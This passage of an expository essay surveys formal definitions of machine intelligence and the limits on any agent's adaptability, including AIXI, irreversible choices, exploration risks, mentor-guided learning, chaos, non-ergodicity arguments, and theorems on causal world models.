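An agent can have a high score and still fail in many environments. An environment with a K of 40 bits has a weight of 2^(−40), or about one in 1.1 trillion, so an agent that failed in it completely would lose less than a trillionth of a point. Forty bits is only enough to store five characters of text. If the shortest program for simulating a power plant took up a kilobyte, that plant would have a weight of roughly one in 10^2408. All the weights sum to at most one, so some finite list of environments holds all but a millionth of the total, and an agent that failed completely in the infinitely many others would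 lose less than a millionth of a point.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the Legg-Hutter definition as infeasible because no system with finite resources could be strong in so many environments. The definition doesn't require this. It gives every agent a score, and a modest program that handles simple environments well may earn a respectable one. Their objection does apply to the view that an agent with a high score can handle any situation. The score is a weighted average across environments, so only a score that reflects perfect performance in every one of them would establish that an AI could adapt to any situation.

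### AIXI and the choice of machine

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. At each step, it considers every possible environment, represented as a program, that fits the whole history of its actions and observations, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then finds the plan with the highest expected reward across these environments, takes the plan's first action and observes the result. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is incomputable.

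Even AIXI doesn't do well everywhere. According to Leike and Hutter, Laurent Orseau proved that it is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it avoids. If it began by expecting that opening a valve would drain the coolant, it might never open the valve and so never learn whether that was true. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because systems that start out with knowledge of roads would drive better, even though they would be worse at almost everything else.

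Another problem is that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a sentence depends on the language. If a 1,000-bit interpreter is enough to make machine B imitate machine A, then every program for A has an equivalent on B that is at most 1,000 bits longer. Switching from A to B can therefore raise the bound for Solomonoff's predictor by at most 1,000 mistakes over an endless sequence. Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that prediction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine.

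In the short run the choice can matter a great deal, because an interpreter can be any size. A 1,000-bit interpreter could lengthen an environment's description from 40 bits to 1,040, which would reduce its weight in the Legg-Hutter score from one in a trillion to about one in 10^313.

For AIXI, the damage can be permanent. Leike and Hutter showed this by constructing what they call a dogmatic prior. The construction starts with any computable policy, such as leaving every valve in the plant where it is. It then defines an environment that behaves as AIXI would otherwise expect while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. Some universal machine assigns this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture of environments a weight of 1/200.

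On that machine, AIXI starts out assigning a probability of about 99 per cent to the hypothesis that touching a valve would be disastrous. That probability doesn't change while AIXI leaves the valves alone, because the two hypotheses then predict the same observations. Touching a valve has an expected value of at most 0.0099, because there is only about a 1 per cent chance of any reward afterwards. AIXI therefore does nothing as long as the expected value of doing nothing is more than 0.01. If an idle plant earned 5 per cent of the reward that a working plant would earn, AIXI would leave it idle forever.

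Since the construction works for any computable policy, a suitable machine can make AIXI behave almost exactly like any program, however foolish. Leike and Hutter also proved that AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible Legg-Hutter score if one machine defines AIXI and another sets the score's weights. With a suitable choice of weights, any computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the highest score. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

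Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent can beat it in one environment without doing worse in another. But the later paper shows that every policy has this property when all computable environments are considered. However bad a policy is, some environment rewards exactly what it does, so the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

These machines are contrived, and a sensible engineer would not choose one, but nobody has found a principle that picks out the natural machines. In 2015 Leike and Hutter saw no answer in sight, though they suggested that extra exploration would ease the problem. An agent that sometimes tried the valves would find out whether its assumptions about them were right, provided it survived the attempt. Without something like this, even the most intelligent agent that anyone has defined can be hopeless because of a bad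 starting assumption.

### Is generality always relative?

Majumdar argues that calling a system "generally intelligent" is meaningless unless the speaker specifies the range of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to measure performance and what resources are available. The short proof of his main theorem is that an agent that does well on one task and badly on another will pass a suitable test that draws only on the first task and fail one that draws only on the second. An agent's lowest expected performance over all possible mixes of a finite set of tasks therefore equals its performance on its worst task.

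An agent that fails far fewer tasks than the definition of generality allows can withstand small changes in the mix of tasks. The claim in the paper's abstract that arbitrarily small changes can destroy an agent's generality is therefore also too strong. The proof works by adding tasks that the agent fails, and it needs a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If an agent may fail 5 per cent of its tasks and currently fails 1 per cent, tasks it fails have to replace a little over 4 per cent of the mix before it stops counting as general.

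Majumdar also concludes that claims of generality that don't depend on a mix of tasks are undefined rather than false. That is true of claims about typical performance. But the claim that a system could adapt to every situation is about the worst case, so it needs no mix, and a single situation the system can't handle refutes it. Majumdar accepts that worst-case claims are well defined, but sets them aside because for a rich set of tasks such guarantees are either unattainable or empty.

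Ebtekar and colleagues look for a bias that would be reasonable to adopt whatever the world is like. They start by observing that most possible predictors could never be used. A program that contained next year's sports results would beat any forecaster, but nobody can write it. They therefore replace the bias towards simplicity with one towards accessibility. In their version of Solomonoff induction, programs can consult everything the learner already has, including its software, data and internet connection, and the method favours programs that are short given those resources. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to specify it for anyone who knows where to find a copy.

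Their main theorem compares this predictor with any rival on any sequence of data. It measures performance by logarithmic loss, the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities a predictor gave to what happened. The rival's advantage is at most the number of bits of information its code contains about the data that the learner didn't already have, plus a constant. A companion theorem shows that no short program can reliably create such information, even with random numbers. This also partly solves the problem of the reference machine, because a learner with access to a better machine can let its programs consult it.

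But the predictor can be as good as any accessible rival and still be wrong. Ebtekar and colleagues say they can't be sure it will predict accurately. In the power plant, it might still be unable to predict what valve seven does. The theorem also doesn't cover choices where the learner can't hedge, such as whether to open the valve.

It also ignores time. The paper suggests that with infinite computation, even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the neural network design used in today's language models.

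Some evidence suggests that real neural networks resemble this ideal. Sterkenburg describes work by Mingard and colleagues, who set a network's parameters at random and recorded which yes/no function it computed. Functions with short descriptions turned up far more often than complicated ones, and their frequency roughly followed 2^(−K), with K approximated by a common compression method. The network was therefore biased toward simple functions before it had seen any data. Ebtekar and colleagues cite an experiment by Grau-Moya and colleagues, in which a network trained on the output of random programs learned to predict new sequences well. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the training data can't fully explain this success, because networks that fit the same data can behave differently on unseen sequences. They call the evidence preliminary and propose investigating how far successful networks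 have a suitable bias before training.

Sterkenburg doubts that comparing networks to Solomonoff induction explains anything. For any computable predictor, however bad, someone can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation that make it count as an approximation of the ideal, so we can't infer from that label alone how well a predictor will do. Neth (2022) makes a related objection in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. Different computable approximations don't always converge on the same predictions. Someone who responds to the incomputability of Solomonoff induction by pointing to approximations therefore can't rely on convergence to make the choice of universal machine harmless. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to find out which particular bias a network has and which kinds of data that bias suits.

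He seems right that "approximates universal induction" is too loose to explain much. But the bias that Mingard and colleagues measured doesn't depend on that phrase. It helps to explain why similar networks can learn many apparently unrelated tasks, if the data in those tasks have short descriptions of the same kind. Networks could then be very general in practice without having a bias that suits every world. How general they would be depends on the world as much as on the networks, and no theorem settles it.

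A better algorithm doesn't always help when a system's bias and data cause it to make mistakes. Some image classifiers learn to tell water birds from land birds by looking for water in the background. Ebtekar and colleagues ask whether the ideal predictor would make the same mistake if given the same photographs. If it wouldn't, a better general-purpose algorithm might fix the problem. Otherwise, the classifier needs more information, such as photographs of ducks on dry land.

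## Situations that no agent can be sure of handling

A learner that lacks information can often get it, as the bird classifier could with more photographs. But sometimes an agent can find out what an action does only by taking it, and the action can't be undone.

### Two doors

An agent stands in front of two doors. One leads to a room where it will receive a reward of 1 on every step forever, and the other leads to a room with no reward. Neither room has an exit, and the agent has no mark, sound or past experience it can use to tell the doors apart.

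An agent can go through only one of two doors. In one possible world the reward is behind the left door, and in the other it is behind the right. The agent observes the same things in both worlds until it goes through a door, so its policy behaves the same way in both until then. Let p and q be the probabilities that it eventually takes the left and right doors, so p + q is at most 1. If a reward on every step is worth 1, the policy's value is at most p in the first world and at most q in the second. Both values can't be above 1/2, because p + q would then be above 1, so no policy can guarantee more than 1/2 across the two worlds. Tossing a coin straight away to choose a door guarantees exactly 1/2, while always choosing left guarantees nothing. With 100 doors and only one good room, the best possible guarantee is 1/100.

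The proof doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence, memory or speed. The same problem can arise in realistic worlds, such as one where a patient must drink from one of two unlabelled bottles, one containing an antidote and the other a poison. So no agent can be sure of avoiding ruin, even on the narrowest reading of "any situation".

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They identify three assumptions that researchers have used to avoid it, each of which changes the problem: that the agent can recover from any mistake, that it knows enough beforehand to avoid disaster, or that it can ask for help.

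An experienced agent may still guess well. If the left door was the good one in nine out of ten similar buildings, choosing left will succeed nine times in ten as long as the pattern holds. But choosing left fails whenever the right door is the good one, and no strategy can guarantee better than a 1/2 chance of success in both cases.

### The cost of trying everything

Asymptotic optimality doesn't penalise an agent for taking the wrong door, because it requires only the best result still possible. Even so, it is hard to achieve. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. Their proof begins with a world that has two actions, "up", which always gives a reward of 1/2, and "down", which always gives 0. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95. The next six steps then carry about 26 per cent of the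 weight of the whole future, so choosing "down" six times in a row is a serious loss, and a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop doing it.

A second world is identical up to that time, but from then on the sixth consecutive "down" and every "down" after it give a reward of 1. The policy never chooses "down" six times in a row, so it never encounters the difference, and its value stays at 1/2 or less. A policy that chose "down" throughout would have a value of about 0.77. The first policy therefore fails in the second world because it had stopped exploring.

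How far ahead the agent looks also matters. If it looks further ahead as it ages, so that at step t it cares about roughly the next t steps, the best rewards in some worlds can come only after a period of low rewards as long as the agent's life so far. Lattimore and Hutter proved that for one such discount rule, no policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal.

Agents with a bounded horizon can avoid this problem by exploring at random times. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will have explored about 14 times, on average, by step one million. It never stops exploring, but the share of its time spent exploring shrinks toward zero. This schedule can still miss events that become increasingly rare. The strongly optimal agent that Cohen and colleagues built in 2019 therefore explores more when it expects to learn more, and sometimes goes on long "expeditions" in search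 of information.

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues studied what endless exploration does to an agent in a dangerous world. They proved that an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying every plan that a program could carry out, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries one such plan in one such situation 50 times and then gives up for good. Some computable world behaves exactly like the real one until the 51st attempt, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would never discover that reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world has a value approaching the maximum, because an agent that had found one would have no reason to look further.

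If one of those plans has at least a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. This chance falls towards zero as the attempts continue, so the agent is eventually destroyed with probability 1 unless the opportunities for destruction run out. Cohen and colleagues call an agent whose opportunities have run out "incapacitated", since an advanced agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself must have lost many ordinary abilities. They point out that even a pen gives a person that capacity.

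In a dangerous world, no agent can be guaranteed both to perform well eventually in every computable environment and to avoid ruin, unless it is incapacitated. This result applies to agents that run forever and never rule out any computable world, so it doesn't predict that real AI systems will destroy themselves. People don't live like this. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't jump, though it bothered him that he could never find out.

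An agent that weighs probabilities may also sensibly stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, an action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gave nothing at step 100 but might start giving 1 at some unknown time. The agent assigns a probability of 102/103 to this never happening. Testing the second action again would lower the value of the agent's future from 0.5 to 0.45 if the action still gave nothing, and could raise it to at most 1 if it gave a reward. The expected value of testing is therefore about 0.455 at best, so the agent stops. If the second action starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent will never find out. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, although it means the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

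### Learning from a mentor

As a remedy, they propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, either a person or a program that people already trust. Mentee assigns probabilities to different explanations of how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. When it doesn't defer to the mentor, it does whatever it expects to earn the most reward. Because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it defers falls to zero. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and possibly better.

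Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a one in five chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The test favoured Mentee because the mentor knew exactly what the agent needed to learn. The theorem also does not guarantee Mentee's safety, since it may still walk into a trap while acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

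In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when an agent can outgrow its mentor. They calculate the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by multiplying its chances in each round, so an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each round has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, an agent must either consult its mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a family that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

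The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that also have to earn reward, assuming that what an agent learns in one state is a guide to similar states. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so falling into a trap counts in full. Under further standard assumptions, both the average shortfall and the rate at which the agent asks questions fall to zero.

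But the guarantee may take effect very slowly. The bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about four million times as many when n is 10. A real agent might learn much faster than this worst case.

Someone who has already looked behind the doors can solve the two-door problem with a single answer, but nobody can give such an answer in a situation that is new to everyone. Cohen and colleagues compare mentoring to parents arranging a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. By adulthood, the child should know which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate. Mentoring is a good way to prepare an agent for a world its mentor roughly understands, but it can't prepare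 the agent for every world.

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Even someone who knows exactly how a system works may be unable to predict it. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the starting conditions grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, an initial error e₀ becomes e₀ × 2^(t/d) after t days. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, so it lasts for

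t = d log₂(E/e₀)

days. The range of a forecast therefore grows only with the logarithm of the precision. If errors double every two days, a thousandfold better measurement adds 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. A millionfold improvement adds 40 days. Forecasting a further year ahead would require measurements about 10^55 times as precise.

Games can be chaotic too. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disc. After twelve bounces, the uncertainty is 244 million times larger, so one the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disc. To predict another 12 bounces, a player would have to locate the ball to within a distance about 4,000 times smaller than a proton. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers a mind with any amount of thinking power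 that is still subject to the laws of physics. Any limit on that mind also applies to everything less intelligent.

The weather may be harder to predict than the formula suggests. In a talk reproduced as *The Butterfly Effect* (2020), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reported that small errors in the large-scale pattern of the weather double in about three days. If these were the only errors, each halving of them would extend the forecast by about three days. But errors in fine details, such as the positions of single clouds, double within hours or less. According to Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Lorenz argued in 1969 that a finer grid therefore brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose a forecast is good for 7 days, halving the grid spacing adds 3.5 days, and each further halving adds half as much as the one before. The forecast range then approaches 14 days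 but never reaches it.

*The real butterfly effect*, a 2014 paper, distinguishes ordinary chaos from cases where no improvement in measurement could extend a forecast beyond a fixed time. It finds evidence of such a limit in simulated atmospheres and in operational weather forecasts. Mathematicians have not yet settled whether the standard equations of fluid flow imply one.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the better an agent can control what happens, the less far ahead it needs to predict. The pinball numbers support this. If a player could nudge the ball back on course after every bounce, the error would grow only fivefold between corrections, instead of 244 million-fold over 12 bounces. People balance brooms on their palms the same way, making constant small adjustments without a long-range forecast. This works only if the agent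 can act often enough and strongly enough, which no one can yet do with the weather.

Many useful predictions are also possible in chaotic systems. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's work, notes that it is often still possible to predict something else about such a system. Nobody can predict where the pinball will be after 20 bounces, but it will almost certainly end up at the bottom. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity. That seems right, because chaos limits people too and so gives them no advantage over a machine.

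### Slow problems and lost games

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments, could lose an unbalanced game and might face intractable predictions. Some problems, such as the Towers of Hanoi with many disks, take too long even for an agent that knows exactly what to do.

Suppose the power plant's controls have a lock with a random 128-bit code, and the lock reveals only whether a guess is right. At 10^18 guesses a second, trying every code would take about 11 trillion years. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster could try every code of only about 138 bits. The length of code a machine can search grows with the logarithm of its speed, and the same kind of logarithmic relationship limits forecasts of chaotic systems.

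If an agent has no clue to a lock's code, it can only try the possible codes, and greater intelligence doesn't shorten that search. A more capable agent might find a clue, such as a note under the keyboard with the code on it. Most difficult problems give the solver more to work with. For example, nobody has proved that there is no fast method for solving the travelling salesman problem, so a more capable agent might find a better algorithm. It might also realise that an approximate answer will do, since a delivery company is usually happy with a route that is nearly the shortest.

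In some games, even the most intelligent possible player would lose from the starting position to an opponent who knew the winning strategy. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 20, and whoever takes the last match wins. The second player can always win by leaving a multiple of four. If the first player takes one match, the second takes three, leaving 16, and so on down to zero. Against a weaker opponent, an intelligent first player might still win by exploiting the first mistake.

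Contests between equally capable agents impose another limit. Suppose two copies of an AI system each show one side of a coin. One copy wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so they can't both win more than half the time. If "any situation" includes a contest with another system, two systems cannot both succeed in every situation. Lattimore and Hutter warn that if an agent's environment is itself a learning agent, the result could be an endless arms race of growing complexity. Becoming more capable helps an agent much less when its opponents improve at the same rate.

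### The argument from non-ergodic environments

None of these limits rules out AI systems that adapt at least as well as people do. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject that possibility in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because nobody can obtain the models it would need.

Their argument depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average across all possible runs. For example, one person who rolls a die 10,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 10,000 people who each roll once. Reinforcement learning researchers such as Cohen and colleagues use the word in a related sense, calling an environment ergodic if an agent can get from any state to any other.

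Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The two multipliers average 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 0.9, a decline of about 5 per cent a round. If many players each start with $100, their mean wealth after 100 rounds should be about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven will be ahead, and a few enormous fortunes account for the high mean.

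Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and that machine learning can guarantee a model will keep working only if the data it receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. In their view, the two distributions will always differ, because human beings and their surroundings are complex systems, which produce non-ergodic behaviour. They conclude that no sample can be adequate and that no machine will acquire the models general intelligence requires. They accept that a computer could simulate a brain if someone supplied the equations and the starting state, but they object that nobody can measure some 10^26 interacting particles, along with everything they interact with.

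The gamble doesn't support the inference from non-ergodicity to distribution shift, AI researchers' term for a changing distribution. The coin is fair in every round, so a learner that had watched past tosses would face the same odds in future and could use what it learned to choose a stake. If the rules let it stake only a quarter of its wealth each round, a win would multiply its total by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9. After 50 wins and 50 losses, $100 would become about $186. The game would still be non-ergodic, but a simple model would be enough to play it well.

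Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, non-ergodicity alone can't establish their conclusion, and they need a separate reason why nobody can model real systems well enough. The lack of a guarantee doesn't provide one, because a system that might fail under distribution shift might also succeed.

Landgrebe and Smith also require too much of a model. According to them, the molecules in a bottle of water behave non-ergodically when someone heats it, yet any cook can predict when water will boil. A thermostat keeps a room warm through weather that nobody could have forecast, because it measures the temperature and responds. It relies only on the fact that turning on the heating makes the room warmer. Landgrebe and Smith grant that partial models of complex systems exist, and deny only that anyone can model their total behaviour.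 But an agent rarely needs to do that, because it only has to know which action will help, and it can correct itself if it was wrong.

The same reasoning would seem to rule out human adaptation. A person also learns from a limited past in a changing, non-ergodic world, and no theorem guarantees that this experience will remain a good guide. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to such processes without any preparation, and that intelligence is this ability. But pilots and surgeons train for years, and evolution prepared their brains over a much longer period. If a brain can respond adequately without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, adaptation doesn't require one.

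Evolution produced brains without a model of anything, and engineers already train neural networks whose inner workings they can't fully describe. Both facts count against an argument Landgrebe and Smith could make, that engineers can't build a machine as adaptable as a brain because they can't model the brain. They also argue that even an exact simulation of a brain couldn't predict an open environment, but it would only have to predict the environment as well as the original brain does. Since Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, they can't appeal to a non-physical ingredient to explain why brains can adapt and machines can't.

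They are right on the narrower points that no learner can be sure of its predictions if the future may differ arbitrarily from the past, and that nobody will ever model the whole of an open world. But non-ergodicity doesn't settle whether AI systems can stay reliable as conditions change, which is an empirical question.

### Which limits a more capable agent can push back

Most of these limits have a part that binds every agent and a part that depends on how capable the agent is.

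| Source of the limit | What binds every agent | What a more capable agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible choices | Without evidence to separate two mirror-image worlds, no policy guarantees more than 1/2 | Find indirect evidence, test on a small scale or ask someone who knows |
| Endless exploration | In a dangerous world, a guarantee of eventual success in every environment ends in destruction or incapacity | Give up the guarantee and avoid tests that aren't worth the risk |
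| Chaos | The range of a forecast grows at best with the logarithm of precision | Measure more precisely, predict averages or make frequent corrections |
| Costly computation | A search without clues takes time in proportion to the number of options | Find clues, invent better algorithms or accept approximate answers |
| Opponents | Nobody beats perfect play from a lost position | Exploit mistakes and stay out of lost positions |
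| Open environments | No past experience guarantees success in an arbitrary future | Learn from more varied experience and respond to feedback |

The limits in the middle column apply at every level of capability, so no generality threshold could remove them, and no AI could be sure of adapting to every situation. An AI could still cope with far more situations than people do, because the right-hand column shows a great deal of room for improvement.

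An agent can't always tell whether its problem has a safe clue to find. The choice about valve seven in the power plant looked just like the choice between two doors, so an engineer may keep looking for a clue until the town loses power.

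## Adaptability: how it is defined and measured, and what it requires

Adaptability is the ability to reach good performance in an unfamiliar environment. A measure of it has to include the resources used in learning, such as time, because an operator who finds the right clue after the town has lost power has learned too late to help. Researchers disagree about which resources to count, and the same two systems can rank in opposite orders under different definitions.

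### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills across some range of tasks. He separates this from skill itself because engineers can use unlimited built-in knowledge or training data to make a system that scores highly on any chosen task but copes with almost nothing else. A fair comparison therefore requires two systems with similar starting knowledge and similar experience. The more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

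Chollet's formal measure sets a level of skill for each task. Leaving out some weights, it then averages the following ratio over the tasks and over the courses of training that reach that level:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it received in training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training doesn't supply. Suppose two systems master a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2 and scores 2, while the other needs 0.5 and scores 1. All these quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly.

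The formula counts information but not time, so a system that takes a year to learn from three examples scores as well as one that takes a second. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates the measure with speed on top of the fraction, and concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. That more limited claim is enough for the question of adaptability.

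The AI researcher Pei Wang has argued since the 1990s that intelligence is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. By "insufficient" he means the system has finite memory and processing power, has to respond in real time, and must accept tasks and facts its makers didn't foresee. This definition excludes AIXI, which has unlimited computation, and makes the condition "given enough time and memory" irrelevant, because an intelligent system never has enough. Adapting in this sense doesn't guarantee success.

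Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues sort definitions by their scope and by whether an AI must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. Their own proposal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, requires only that an AI can learn to outdo people. They argue that definitions based on doing tasks need a separate test for each of an endless list of tasks, whereas definitions based on learning have a single measure, the time a system takes to acquire a new skill.

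That advantage is smaller than it looks, because someone still has to choose which skills to time. A system might learn a language in an hour but never learn to juggle. Measuring only speed also ignores prior knowledge, so a system that already has a skill would seem to acquire it instantly. Chollet's definition accounts for this prior knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to his, but they reject his view that progress in AI should be measured against human intelligence, since machines can surpass people through self-play without imitating them.

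### A thousand skills or a fast learner

Suppose there are three AI systems. Catalogue has a thousand skills and can't learn any more. Apprentice has ten skills and learns a new one each day from 20 examples. Crammer also has ten and learns a new one in an hour, but needs 50,000 examples. All three perform equally well at the skills they have.

| What counts | Catalogue or Apprentice? | Apprentice or Crammer? |
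|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can do today | Catalogue | Equal |
| Chollet's efficiency | Apprentice | Apprentice, if their priors are similar |
| Wang's adaptation | Apprentice | Depends on how well each uses its resources |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Apprentice, if it can come to exceed people | Crammer, on the same condition |

Catalogue gets no credit for its thousand skills under Chollet's measure, because its makers supplied the solutions and left it nothing to generalise. Apprentice will also have a thousand skills after 990 days if it forgets none. But if it never gets better than a competent amateur at anything it learns, it doesn't have superhuman adaptable intelligence, however fast it learns.

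Crammer is the better choice where examples are easy to get, as in a simulator, and Apprentice is better where each example is a patient or a real power plant. A utility whose plant is among the thousand that Catalogue can run should probably buy Catalogue. *On the universal definition of intelligence* holds that a definition of this kind can be more or less useful, but not true or false, a view it takes from Wang, who adapted it from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Catalogue's skills are poor evidence that an AI could adapt to any situation, because that claim covers situations that nobody put on the list. To be useful for judging the claim, a definition also has to require results and count both time and data.

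### Enough different responses

However fast a system learns, it can adapt only if it has useful actions available. The psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby stated the simplest requirement in 1956, in his law of requisite variety. Suppose a plant can develop eight faults, its controller has four valve settings, and under any one setting, different faults lead to different outcomes. The controller must use the same setting for at least two faults, and those two will lead to different outcomes, so it can't produce the desired outcome for every fault.

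In general, a system that faces D possible disturbances and has R possible responses is left with at least D/R possible outcomes. For example, eight equally likely faults carry three bits of uncertainty, and four settings can remove at most two bits, so at least one bit remains.

The law assumes that one response can't deal with two disturbances, but a concrete shell protects a reactor from hail, wind and birds without responding to any of them. The controller can also use its responses in sequence. Its four settings give 16 sequences of two, and a keyboard with 30 keys can produce about 590 trillion strings of ten characters. An AI that can write programs or operate machinery has such a variety of responses that something else usually limits it first.

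One of them is time, since long sequences take longer to carry out. Another is information. If the controller has all eight settings but its gauges can only sort the faults into four pairs, it has to treat both faults in a pair alike, and at least two outcomes remain, as before.

### A model of the world

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem is weaker than the title suggests. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that it shows only that some optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. A controller that never adjusts a valve also meets that condition without modelling anything, because it responds to every state in the same way.

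Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about causal models. A causal model specifies which things influence which others, and how strongly, so it predicts what will happen when someone intervenes. Records might show that pumps with worn seals often leak, but we can't tell from that alone whether worn seals cause leaks or leaks wear out seals. Fitting new seals stops the leaks only if worn seals cause them.

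Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision, which affects its reward but not the environment, as when a system classifies an image. Someone may intervene on any variable, by fixing its value or altering it by a set rule, or may choose among such interventions at random with known probabilities. The agent knows which change has occurred and makes the best decision after every one, without retraining. They prove that in almost all such problems, the agent's decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its reward. The exceptions are finely tuned coincidences in which a variable makes no difference to the expected reward.

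The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose a system must report whether a pump is leaking, and earns 1 for a correct report and 0 for a wrong one. It can't see the pump, but it knows that the engineers have fitted a worn seal with probability q, and have otherwise repaired the pump so that it can't leak. If a worn seal causes a leak with probability p, the chance of a leak is qp, and the best report switches from "sound" to "leaking" as qp passes 1/2. If the system switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. A similar test with a new seal might give 0.3, which would show that the seal's condition affects leaks.

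An imperfect agent yields an approximate model. If the system's expected reward is always within 0.02 of the best possible, it may switch anywhere between a 49 and a 51 per cent chance of a leak, so p lies between about 0.78 and 0.82. When the shortfall in reward is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it, and the model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an agent with a good approximate causal model has enough information to choose nearly optimal policies after any of these changes.

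This makes some kinds of adaptation impossible to guarantee from data alone. If a system's training data fit both explanations of the leaks equally well, no learning algorithm can ensure that it will cope with every change to the seals. But the theorem applies only to an agent that copes with an enormous set of changes, and one that copes with fewer may need to know much less. The theorem also excludes most control problems, where actions change the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to such cases.

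*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that pursues new goals in an environment whose rules stay fixed. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe everything in it and affect it through its actions. The paper's theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so the agent can never get permanently stuck. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

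A world model here means an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. The theorem is that anyone who can query the agent's policy can work out an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent a bet. Suppose a valve sticks on 30 per cent of attempts to open it. The agent has to open it 100 times, and its first action commits it to aiming for either at most r failures or more than r. When r is small, a good agent bets on more than r failures, and it switches to the other option when r reaches about 30. An observer who sees the switch can infer that the valve sticks about 30 per cent of the time, without ever seeing it opened. The proof needs every state to be reachable because the agent must be able to return to the same state for each attempt. If one wrong opening permanently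 drained the coolant, the agent could not make the remaining attempts.

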